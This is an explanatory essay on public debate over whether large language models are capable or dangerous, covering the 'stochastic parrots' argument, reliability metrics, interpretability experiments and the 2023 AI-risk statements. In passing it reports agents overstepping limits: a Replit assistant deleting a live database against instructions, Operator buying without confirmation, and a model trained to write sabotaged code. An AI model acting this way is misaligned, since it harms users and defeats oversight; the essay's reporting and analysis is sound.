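# AI as hype, copy or con: how AI is dismissed, how it is feared, and what this does to the debate about power

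## What is in dispute: whether AI is capable and whether it is dangerous

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as translating a letter, playing chess or writing software. Since 2021 the public argument about AI has mostly been about large language models (LLMs), which produce text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some people describe these systems as imitation, plagiarism or a swindle, while others consider them capable and fear them for that reason. Both camps tend to distrust the companies that build LLMs, but they often want different things from governments because they disagree about what the systems can do.

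Even the name "AI" is in dispute. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth and calls it a marketing term from its first use. She objects that it makes protein-folding software, chess programs and chatbots sound like one flexible machine, when each is a separate system that engineers built for its purpose. That is true of her examples but fits LLMs less well, since a single LLM can summarise documents, write code and answer exam questions.

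### From predicting words to taking actions

An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers ("weights") that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers collect an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and first use it in a stage called pre-training. They give the network a stretch of text without its continuation, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next piece (a word or part of one). An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the weights so that the right one would have been slightly more probable. Nobody writes the rules of grammar or the capital of France into the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, pre-training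 involves billions or trillions of examples, weeks or months of computing, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To write, the finished network picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

A model at this stage continues text plausibly and does little else. When asked a question, it may respond with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it again, using rewards. In one method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more probable. In another, a computer checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by checking a sum or running a piece of code, and rewards the model if it is. The claim in the public dispute that an LLM "only predicts the next word" is still true of how it produces text. But after training with rewards, a word can be probable because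 similar words led to correct answers, whether or not people often wrote it on the internet.

Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark that starts up high, goes through a grinder and ends up under water. A model without intermediate steps answered "a sugar cube" and gave a fluent justification. A model with them tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and settled on coffee beans. Whether this counts as reasoning is disputed. Bender's alternative explanation is that the system models which word forms tend to follow which, and the people who test it read reasoning into the result.

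The last step turns text into action. An AI agent is an LLM inside ordinary software that carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a page, running a program or changing a file. The software returns the result to the model as new text, the model writes the next command, and this repeats until the task ends or something breaks. An agent can therefore do harm, for example by deleting a file, before anyone reads what the model wrote, while a chatbot's false sentence misleads only those who believe it.

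### Five claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI "works", or that it doesn't, may be talking about whether it understands, is capable, is reliable, changes the economy, or is dangerous. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

Chess shows that a system can be very capable at a task without understanding it. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A program of this type works through the legal moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best outcome the opponent can't prevent. It can do all this without grasping what a king is or why anyone would want to win. Critics called this brute force, which was a roughly accurate description of the method, but Deep Blue had still won. Capability here means what a system can get done,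 as measured by its performance on tasks, whatever one concludes about its understanding. The core of the 2021 "stochastic parrot" argument is about understanding, and a reader could accept it fully and still expect an LLM to pass a law exam.

LLMs do pass such exams. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on evidence from before December 2025, gives scores above 90% on undergraduate-level tests in subjects from chemistry to law, and five out of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025 under competition-like conditions. The same generation of systems invented facts, stumbled on some basic tasks and did worse in languages with little text online, an unevenness that the experts call "jagged". Bender distrusts the whole inference from test scores. A benchmark, she argues, is a finite set of questions, and nobody may extrapolate from it to a general ability without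 a theory of how the system produces its answers. The safety experts partly concede this: some models have trained on the very questions that test them, and laboratory results often seem to overstate usefulness outside. That is a reason to want better tests, and hardly a reason to think the mathematics went unsolved. (The quarrel of 2025 over whether AI had stopped improving was about capability too.)

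Reliability is a separate matter, and sceptics have some of their best evidence on it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They also propose ways to measure reliability. For consistency, they run an agent several times on each task, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

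Suppose two agents each succeed at half their tasks. The first always succeeds at the same half and fails at the rest, so it scores 1 for consistency. The second has an even chance on every task, so it scores 0. Their accuracy is the same, but only the first agent's owner can learn which tasks to give it.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether an agent copes with a rephrased instruction or a faulty tool, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how severe its violations are. They left severity out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a catastrophe once would still have a good average. Across 15 models released over about two years, they found that accuracy had improved much more than reliability. They used only two benchmarks, and how much weight each measure deserves depends on the job. Still, the finding helps explain how people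 can truthfully report both astonishing results and serious failures from agents.

A capable technology can also take years to raise measured productivity. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) points to the "productivity paradox", in which computers spread in the 1970s and 1980s but large productivity gains came only after a substantial delay. Flat productivity figures are therefore weak evidence that AI can't do anything, though economists disagree about how far AI will follow the same pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some studies in which developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20 to 30% faster. It also reports no effect on overall employment, but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few exposed occupations such as writing. Given these findings, an impressive demonstration is weak evidence that most office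 jobs are about to disappear.

AI can be dangerous when it works as well as when it fails. According to the same experts, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In these cases the danger comes from AI that works. The Replit incident was a failure, though the assistant had to be capable enough for someone to have given it access to the database.

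### How a description settles the argument in advance

People usually argue about AI by choosing one description of it rather than weighing each claim separately. Sociologists call this a frame, meaning a way of describing a subject that settles what the problem is, who is to blame and what people should do about it. To someone who describes a chatbot as plagiarism, the problem is theft, the companies that took the books are to blame, and the remedy lies in copyright law. To someone who describes the same chatbot as a swindle, the problem is false advertising and the remedy is to stop buying. To someone who describes it as a hazardous technology, the problem is what it can do, and the remedy is testing before release, or a halt. These descriptions can all be true at once, since a company could train a dangerous system on stolen books and also oversell it, but each makes the others seem irrelevant.

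Anthis and colleagues studied such frames in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and in 57 interviews with AI professionals. They held 30 of the interviews in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and 27 in 2023, after it. They found three recurring debates. The first, about method, is whether engineers design an AI system's abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge from scale. The second, about mind, is where AI falls between a passive tool and something like a digital person. The third, about morality, is mainly whether to speed development up or slow it down. Rival groups promote their favoured frames in what sociologists call framing contests. The interviews cover people inside the industry, so they offer little evidence of what people outside it think. But separating the debate about mind from the one about morality is useful, because in public argument people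 often treat the claim that AI is a mere tool as an answer to whether development should slow down.

### Four positions on two questions

The two main questions are whether AI is capable and whether it is dangerous. Yes-or-no answers to both give four possible positions. Each has defenders, though no defender's views fit one perfectly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds, fairly cautiously, that AI is capable and dangerous. It judges that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed for the gravest scenario, in which AI systems permanently escape human control, but were improving in relevant ones.

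Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, thinks AI is capable and fear of it is mostly misplaced. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he expects large gains in education, science and growth, and calls the idea that software will decide to kill its makers a category error. He grants that criminals will use AI, but thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with them.

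Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, comes nearest to denying both that AI is capable and that it is dangerous. In an October 2024 interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, ranked current AI below a house cat in intelligence and dismissed talk of an existential threat as "complete B.S." His denials are limited to present systems and the threat to human survival. He has never denied that AI is useful, or that a different approach may produce much better systems.

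Others think AI is far weaker than its sellers claim and are alarmed all the same. Bender, for example, calls AI a parlour trick. She draws on a survey of documented AI failures by Raji and colleagues (2022). Some systems had been given an impossible task, such as telling from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. Others failed because of engineering faults or broke down in everyday use, and sellers made all of this worse by overstating what their products could do. In Bender's account, officials let automated processes deny people social benefits, nobody can then say who made the decision, and poorly paid workers labour behind products that companies advertise as automatic. A New York City government chatbot, one of the failures Rabanser and colleagues mention, harmed the people who relied on it because it did its job badly, giving businesses illegal advice.

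| | Sees serious danger | Sees little danger |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks AI is capable | *International AI Safety Report 2026*: misuse, malfunction, possible loss of control | Andreessen: large benefits, manageable misuse |
| Thinks AI falls far short of the claims | Bender: faulty systems, hidden labour, lost accountability | LeCun: present systems too limited to threaten humanity |

So people can dismiss AI's abilities and still care about its effects. But the two positions in the left-hand column lead to different demands. If the danger is that systems fail, a regulator can require proof that a product works and ban its sale without it. That test would do nothing about a system that is dangerous because it finds security holes extremely well.

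### The ELIZA effect and the AI effect

Two old errors pull people's judgement of these questions in opposite directions, and both appear in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966). Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written a program that held typed conversations. It scanned each sentence for keywords, chose the one with the highest rank, and applied a template that could reuse the user's words. "I am very unhappy these days" could become "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" When the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or went back to something from earlier in the conversation. Weizenbaum had it play a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in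 asking. Weizenbaum wrote that the speaker supplies the knowledge and insight that the other party seems to have.

People took to ELIZA anyway. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and some psychologists were excited that it might widen access to therapy. The tendency to see a mind in a simple program became known as the ELIZA effect. Bender's explanation is that we make sense of a sentence by asking what its author must have meant, so we imagine an author even when a mechanical process wrote it. Not everyone accepts that the users were fooled. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, in *The Second Self* (1984), observed that many of them avoided questions that would confuse the program because they wanted to keep the illusion going. Either way, a moving conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot understands it.

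The opposite error is the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling something AI once it works. Weizenbaum described it before it had a name. He wrote that once a program is explained in plain language, its magic crumbles, and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves it from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, later noted in *Machines Who Think* that each problem stopped counting as evidence of intelligence as soon as a machine solved it. This happened with chess, reading print and recognising speech. The reclassification is sometimes justified, since Deep Blue arguably taught people that chess was a worse test of intelligence than they had supposed. It becomes a mistake when people conclude from "that is only search" or "that is only statistics" that a system can't do much.

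That last step would have been sound for ELIZA, which had so few rules that anyone who read them could see where the program would fail. An LLM's developers, by contrast, can describe its training in a page, as above, but they understand its inner workings poorly. They can't work out from the description of the training which tasks the model will manage, so they have to test it on those tasks.

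## The "stochastic parrots" paper of 2021 and the slogan it became

People who dismiss LLMs often argue that the models string words together by probability without understanding any of them. They often call the models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The phrase comes from a paper of March 2021, but most of the reasoning behind it had appeared eight months earlier.

In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, objected to colleagues who wrote that models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 "understood" text. They argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, no matter how much it is trained on.

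Their argument depends on some narrow definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, pixels, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is the relation between an expression and the "communicative intent", which is what a speaker uses the expression to get across. They write this relation as a set of pairs, *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, where *E* contains expressions and *I* contains intents. Understanding an expression means working back from it to the intent. The intent is about something outside language, such as a window that someone wants open or something abstract like a bank account. They use "language model" only for a system trained solely to predict strings of text.

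### The octopus test

Bender and Koller make their case with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and type messages to each other over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Feeling lonely, it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

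O can handle small talk, because its replies only have to sound like something B would write. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for B's suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It answers "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote when A used similar words, and A may well accept the reply because she assumes that somebody meant it. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O's reply would expose it as an impostor if A survived long enough to notice.

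Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear example. In one continuation, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store.

Bender and Koller put no limit on the octopus's intelligence or on how long it may listen. It fails because nothing it has access to connects the words to coconuts and bears. They make the same point with computer code. Suppose a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees what any program returns for a given input. If someone then asks it to run a program, it has no information from which to work out the result. Bender and Koller admit that this test is unfair because the training data lack the information it requires, which is the point they want to make.

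### From the octopus to the parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used this argument as one part of a broader attack on the race to build ever larger models. Of its four authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led Google's research team on AI ethics, and Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington. The paper calls a language model a stochastic parrot, which it defines as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how likely the forms are to combine and "without any reference to meaning".

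They add that such a system generates text without any communicative intent, model of the world, or model of the reader's state of mind. If the text seems coherent, the reader has supplied the coherence, as A did for the octopus.

The claim had become stronger since 2020, and the most quotable sentence of the 2021 paper left out qualifications that Bender and Koller had made earlier. They had granted that models learn "some reflection of meaning" that is very useful in applications, and that models might become components of a system that does understand. They had also described the octopus in their thought experiment as a very accurate predictor, and an accurate predictor doesn't stitch words together haphazardly.

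The argument of the two papers comes down to three premises:

1. A language model's training data contain only form.
2. Meaning links form to something outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information for a learner to work out that link.

It follows that such a model can't learn meaning. People who repeat the argument tend to give the first two premises and go straight to the conclusion, but it doesn't follow without the third. Data can carry information about things they don't contain. Tree rings, for example, record droughts, although there is no weather in the wood. (Bender could fairly reply that whoever reads the rings already knows what rain is.)

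### Whether models still learn from text alone

GPT-2 and GPT-3 fitted the first premise, but today's chatbots don't. Bender and Koller had already written that if developers add "grounding", a model could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the added data represent what speakers intend. Their examples of such data include text paired with photographs, and dialogues with a record of whether each exchange succeeded. They also conceded that public Java code contains unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input, and that a learner equipped to recognise them would have partial grounding.

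Training by reward supplies some of this. Rewards for code that runs correctly give the model information about what code does, which the Java example withheld, and people's ratings give it a record of which answers succeeded. Dan Kagan-Kans makes the objection in general terms in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay about how left-wing writers treat the technology. Ratings provide limited information, though, because they show that somebody liked an answer but not what that person meant by the question.

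Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, that must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Developers now make the connection by training models on pictures together with text about them. Agents go further. Bender and Koller list computer file systems among the abstract worlds that people's intents can concern, so an agent that deletes last year's backups on request has linked an expression to something outside language.

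Bender and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2021. They wrote that steering a model's output towards a style or topic doesn't give it communicative intent, and that one way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. That is a good question to ask a company, but it is no longer about training data. In her 2026 encyclopedia entry, Bender maintains that chatbots are "at a fundamental level" only manipulating linguistic form, and she discusses the people who rate a model's answers as an example of hidden labour. Her 2020 concessions raise the question of whether those ratings add the missing link, and repeating that the systems manipulate form doesn't answer it. The first premise is false as stated for current chatbots, but a weaker version, that they learn mostly from text, is still plausible.

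### Whether meaning must lie outside language

Bender and Koller say they made their definition of meaning as general as they could. But philosophers disagree about what meaning is, and some hold that a word's meaning is largely its role in reasoning. On this view, someone knows what "aunt" means if she can infer that an aunt is female and has a niece or nephew, and pointing at aunts would add little. Text records enormous numbers of such connections, so it can teach a good deal of meaning in this sense.

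On another view, words must be linked to the world, but each speaker doesn't have to supply the link. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had learned it from other speakers who could tell the difference. Bender and Koller count it against the octopus that it couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects, but Putnam would have failed the same test with elms.

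A defender of the octopus test can reply that Putnam belonged to a community of speakers and intended to talk about the trees they talked about, whereas a text predictor intends nothing. Bender and Koller make a similar argument about the slogan "meaning is use", often attributed to Ludwig Wittgenstein. They write that use is what people do with words to communicate, not the distribution of words in a collection of texts.

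They also draw on research about children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief contact with a speaker in the room, but not after hearing them on television or radio. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about a learner that takes in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and works by quite different means.

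So the second premise is a respectable position in an unsettled dispute. Test scores can't refute it, because it is a claim about what the word "meaning" should cover.

### What predicting text can teach

The third premise is easier to test, partly because Bender and Koller drew a prediction from it. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got back seven, six, ten, five and a piece of dialogue with no number in it. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM". The claim was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI's researchers had described GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text and could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few worked examples.

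If GPT-3 could add without understanding numbers, as a calculator does, then GPT-2's failure to add was never evidence about whether it understood them.

Bender and Koller had also considered the objection that enough text might be sufficient. They replied that people constantly form new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise. A learner might instead extract parts from the text and recombine them to answer messages it has never seen. One has to look inside the network to find out whether it memorises or recombines.

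By 2020 researchers had begun to look inside language models. They knew that the lists of numbers with which networks represent words place similar words close together, and Hewitt and Manning (2019) had recovered something like grammatical trees from the numbers inside BERT. Bender and Koller accepted these results but called them a weak reflection of meaning. Niven and Kao (2019) had found evidence that supported their view. They took a test of argument comprehension on which BERT did surprisingly well and added altered copies of its questions, so that certain words no longer gave the answer away. BERT's score fell to the level of guessing. It was therefore reasonable in 2020 to be sceptical about what a good score showed.

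In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced the internal steps of a small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then arrived at Austin, and the researchers could see and manipulate the Texas step. When it wrote verse, it selected possible rhymes before starting a line, then wrote the line to end on one of them. Anthropic's summary gives the example of a couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit". The summary also reports that some of the same internal features were active whichever language the text was in, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

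Even training on the next word alone rewards a little planning ahead. A comment on the forum LessWrong, under *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, explains this with the word "astronomer". A model that is about to write "an" predicts better if it has already worked out which noun will follow.

### The experiments of July 2026

A larger study followed in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to know which words a model is disposed to say later, at each stage of its processing. At every layer ℓ the network holds a long list of numbers, *h*, for each piece of text. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in that list would alter the list in the final layer, at the same position *t* and at every later position *t*′. They averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

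*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

Averaging removes what is specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to use a word. The researchers then multiplied an internal state by *J*ℓ and applied the network's last step, which converts the numbers into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words can be read as those the model is ready to output but hasn't. The researchers named the technique the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for such a table of derivatives, and called the patterns it finds the J-space.

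Some of these words appear neither in the prompt nor in the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, gives the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through, and the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the network had stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, a single edit would have changed one answer at most.

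Another experiment partly supports the sceptics. When the team suppressed the J-space completely, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, and its summaries and rhymes became worse than those of a much smaller model. In a related test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the network. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Yet it continued the passage in perfect Spanish. A model can therefore produce fluent text without the machinery it uses for reasoning, which is a good reason to follow Bender in not treating fluency as proof of anything.

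These are a company's findings about its own products, and the outside comments on them are not replications. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* consists of responses that the company invited. Two of the commentators, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the study. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discloses that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers and that the report changed partly in response, which makes them something like referees. Anthropic has released its code and a demonstration on models whose weights are public, so others can check the method. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. In its basic form, for instance, it finds only concepts that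 correspond to a single piece of text in the model's vocabulary.

The study's reception also shows that people overstate what AI is as well as understate it. *J-Space* (2026), an introduction on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, jokes about headlines claiming that Anthropic had found consciousness. Anthropic had written that the results don't show whether Claude is conscious or feels anything.

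How much of the parrot argument survives these findings about internal representations depends on the version. The 2020 version can survive them, because Bender and Koller had already argued that such patterns lack an interpretation in the world. The pattern for "spider" is connected to webs and eight legs, but those connections lead to further patterns, and no experiment of this kind can show that any of them is connected to an actual spider.

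The 2021 description holds up less well. If one edit changes a country's capital, language and currency together, the system has at least a rough model of how some things in the world relate, and isn't stitching phrases together haphazardly. This structure doesn't depend on training by reward, since Anthropic reports that the J-space is already present after pre-training. Bender's other explanation, that people read reasoning into the output, is hard to apply here, because seeing that an 8 has become a 6 requires no generous interpretation. She has asked for a theory of how these systems produce their answers before anyone credits them with abilities, and experiments like these are a start on one.

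### Danger without understanding

Even if Bender is right that LLMs understand nothing, they could still be as capable as Deep Blue was at chess. Her own treatment of translation allows for this. Bender and Koller discuss models that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no paired translations. If these models became as accurate as ones trained on pairs, Bender and Koller say they would infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, although the result would seem to contradict their conclusion.

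In 2026 Bender returns to translation with a sentence about police who deny protesters a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence. Someone translating this into French has to decide who "they" are to choose the right pronoun. Bender writes that in the general case this takes understanding and knowledge of society, though patterns in the text can approximate it. A model that always chose the right pronoun could therefore count as a very good approximation.

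This is consistent, but if success at a task never shows that a system understands, then we can't use a lack of understanding to predict which tasks it will fail.

Concluding that AI is not dangerous because it does not understand is worse, and it contradicts the paper that coined the phrase "stochastic parrots". Bender and colleagues wrote mainly about the dangers of systems that, in their view, understood nothing.

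"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that some harms arise before anyone uses a model. It cited an estimate that training a single BERT model took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. It asked whether it was fair that people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, their own language. The paper also objected to the training data. OpenAI had collected GPT-2's text by following links from Reddit, and two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. The developers of another large dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, which also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. The paper argued that nobody can trace the harm done by a dataset too big to document,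 and proposed that developers collect only as much data as they can afford to document.

Other harms come from using the models. A model trained on such text reproduces its slurs and stereotypes, and a classifier built on it may disadvantage people who never learn that a model was involved. Extremists could use a model to fill a recruitment forum with invented members. Larger models proved more vulnerable than smaller ones to a technique for extracting personal information from their training data. Fluent translation can hide errors. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

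The software failed in the case of the arrest, but the invented extremists would be dangerous only if the text was convincing. None of these cases depends on whether the system understood what it was saying, and the same is true of later systems. To test their lens, Anthropic's researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. That code would be just as dangerous to run if the model had no communicative intent.

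### How the phrase travelled

The paper was famous before it was published. In December 2020 Gebru left Google in a dispute over it. By her account, managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees, and the company then fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation. It dismissed Mitchell two months later. The published version lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". In her slides for a September 2021 talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credits three more colleagues, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, whose names are not on the paper.

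The affair raised a serious question about whether a company will let its employees criticise its products. It also gave people a reason to take sides on a paper they hadn't read. When Bender and Mitchell appeared on The TWIML AI Podcast in March 2021, in the episode *Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, the description mentioned the controversy and promised to concentrate on "the message of the paper itself", which suggests that the controversy was already overshadowing that message.

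On 4 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender reads this as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined his claim to be building artificial intelligence. She places the tweet in a long history of explaining people by comparing them to the latest machine. Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, and Herbert Spencer compared it to a piano.

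Altman's joke implies that if human brains also work by prediction, then prediction is no sign of a lack of intelligence. Kagan-Kans makes the point seriously, asking those who believe in human uniqueness to show that the brain isn't doing something similar. But the octopus test is compatible with the idea that people predict. It depends on A and B having seen coconuts when the octopus hasn't, and two good predictors can differ in that way. The joke replaced a question about training data with one about whether humans are special, and much of the later quarrel was about the second question.

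"Spicy autocomplete" dropped even the claim about meaning that "stochastic parrot" had kept. Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and critic of the technology industry, called AI "just a word guessing program" in a speech he published in December 2025, and elsewhere called it a "spicy autocomplete machine". Autocomplete reminds people of the phone feature that suggests the next word, which everyone knows is feeble, so the nickname implies that AI is feeble too without arguing for it. It describes the last step, in which the network picks a word, and leaves out whatever happened inside the network to make that word likely.

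Kagan-Kans collected passages from four American magazines that repeat versions of the idea. The *New Republic*'s is the closest to the source. It denies that chatbots can think or understand language, and it echoes the 2021 paper's concern with costs by mentioning the computing power, data and labour they require. *N+1* denies them judgement and intelligence but grants them "unrivaled pattern-processing power", which is a large concession. The *New York Review of Books* calls them plagiarists that rearrange fragments of existing text. The octopus test doesn't support this separate accusation of copying, since O's replies could have been entirely new and still have meant nothing to O.

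The passage from the *Nation* goes furthest. According to the passage, AI "knows" things only as a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5, so nobody can count on it to learn and develop as a human would. This turns a claim about understanding into a prediction about ability. The comparison also weakens the argument, since a calculator gets its sums right without understanding anything.

Kagan-Kans chose these passages to support a thesis about the political left, so they show that the idea had reached such magazines but not how much of their coverage it made up. He also cites a social media post with more than 70,000 likes, whose writer claimed that ChatGPT doesn't know things but "autocompletes sentences" and makes things up. By this point, the popular version of the argument had lost the paper's definition of meaning and its exception for grounded data, as well as its discussion of the Maldives,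 the filtered web pages and the man whom police arrested for saying good morning.

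## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge that warnings are advertising

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to support a claim that the paper's authors rejected. The citation appears in the institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The institute also wanted new regulators, liability for harm, and watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real.

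Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, among them Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Bengio also signed, and the total later passed 31,000. A few of the early names were fakes; PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping.

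The parrots paper is the first work cited in the letter's footnotes, as support for the statement that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. Its authors had argued that language models have no grasp of meaning. They replied on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that talk of powerful digital minds lures people into trusting chatbots and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They blamed longtermism, roughly the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They complained that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted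 laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

The complaint was partly unfair. The institute had asked whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda, and had written that unelected tech leaders mustn't make such decisions. The four authors quoted that line and agreed with it. But the institute didn't mention the workers traumatised by filtering AI output, or the artists whose work companies had taken. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". According to PC Gamer, the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor.

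### The one-sentence statement of May

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability of extinction and proposes no measure against it. The center wanted to open up discussion and make widely known how many experts took such risks seriously.

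Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signatories. This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with LeCun. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center also highlighted climate scientists, pandemic specialists, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia, and noted that no leader of Meta had signed. It went too far in describing this coalition as "establishing" that the risk was one of the world's most important problems, since a list of names is evidence only that those people think so.

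The statement drew suspicion within hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called the center's funding opaque. He speculated that the campaign was connected with executives' calls for regulation, which might let them help write the rules. The newspaper also quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that talk of doom helped sales.

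### Criti-hype and fear as marketing

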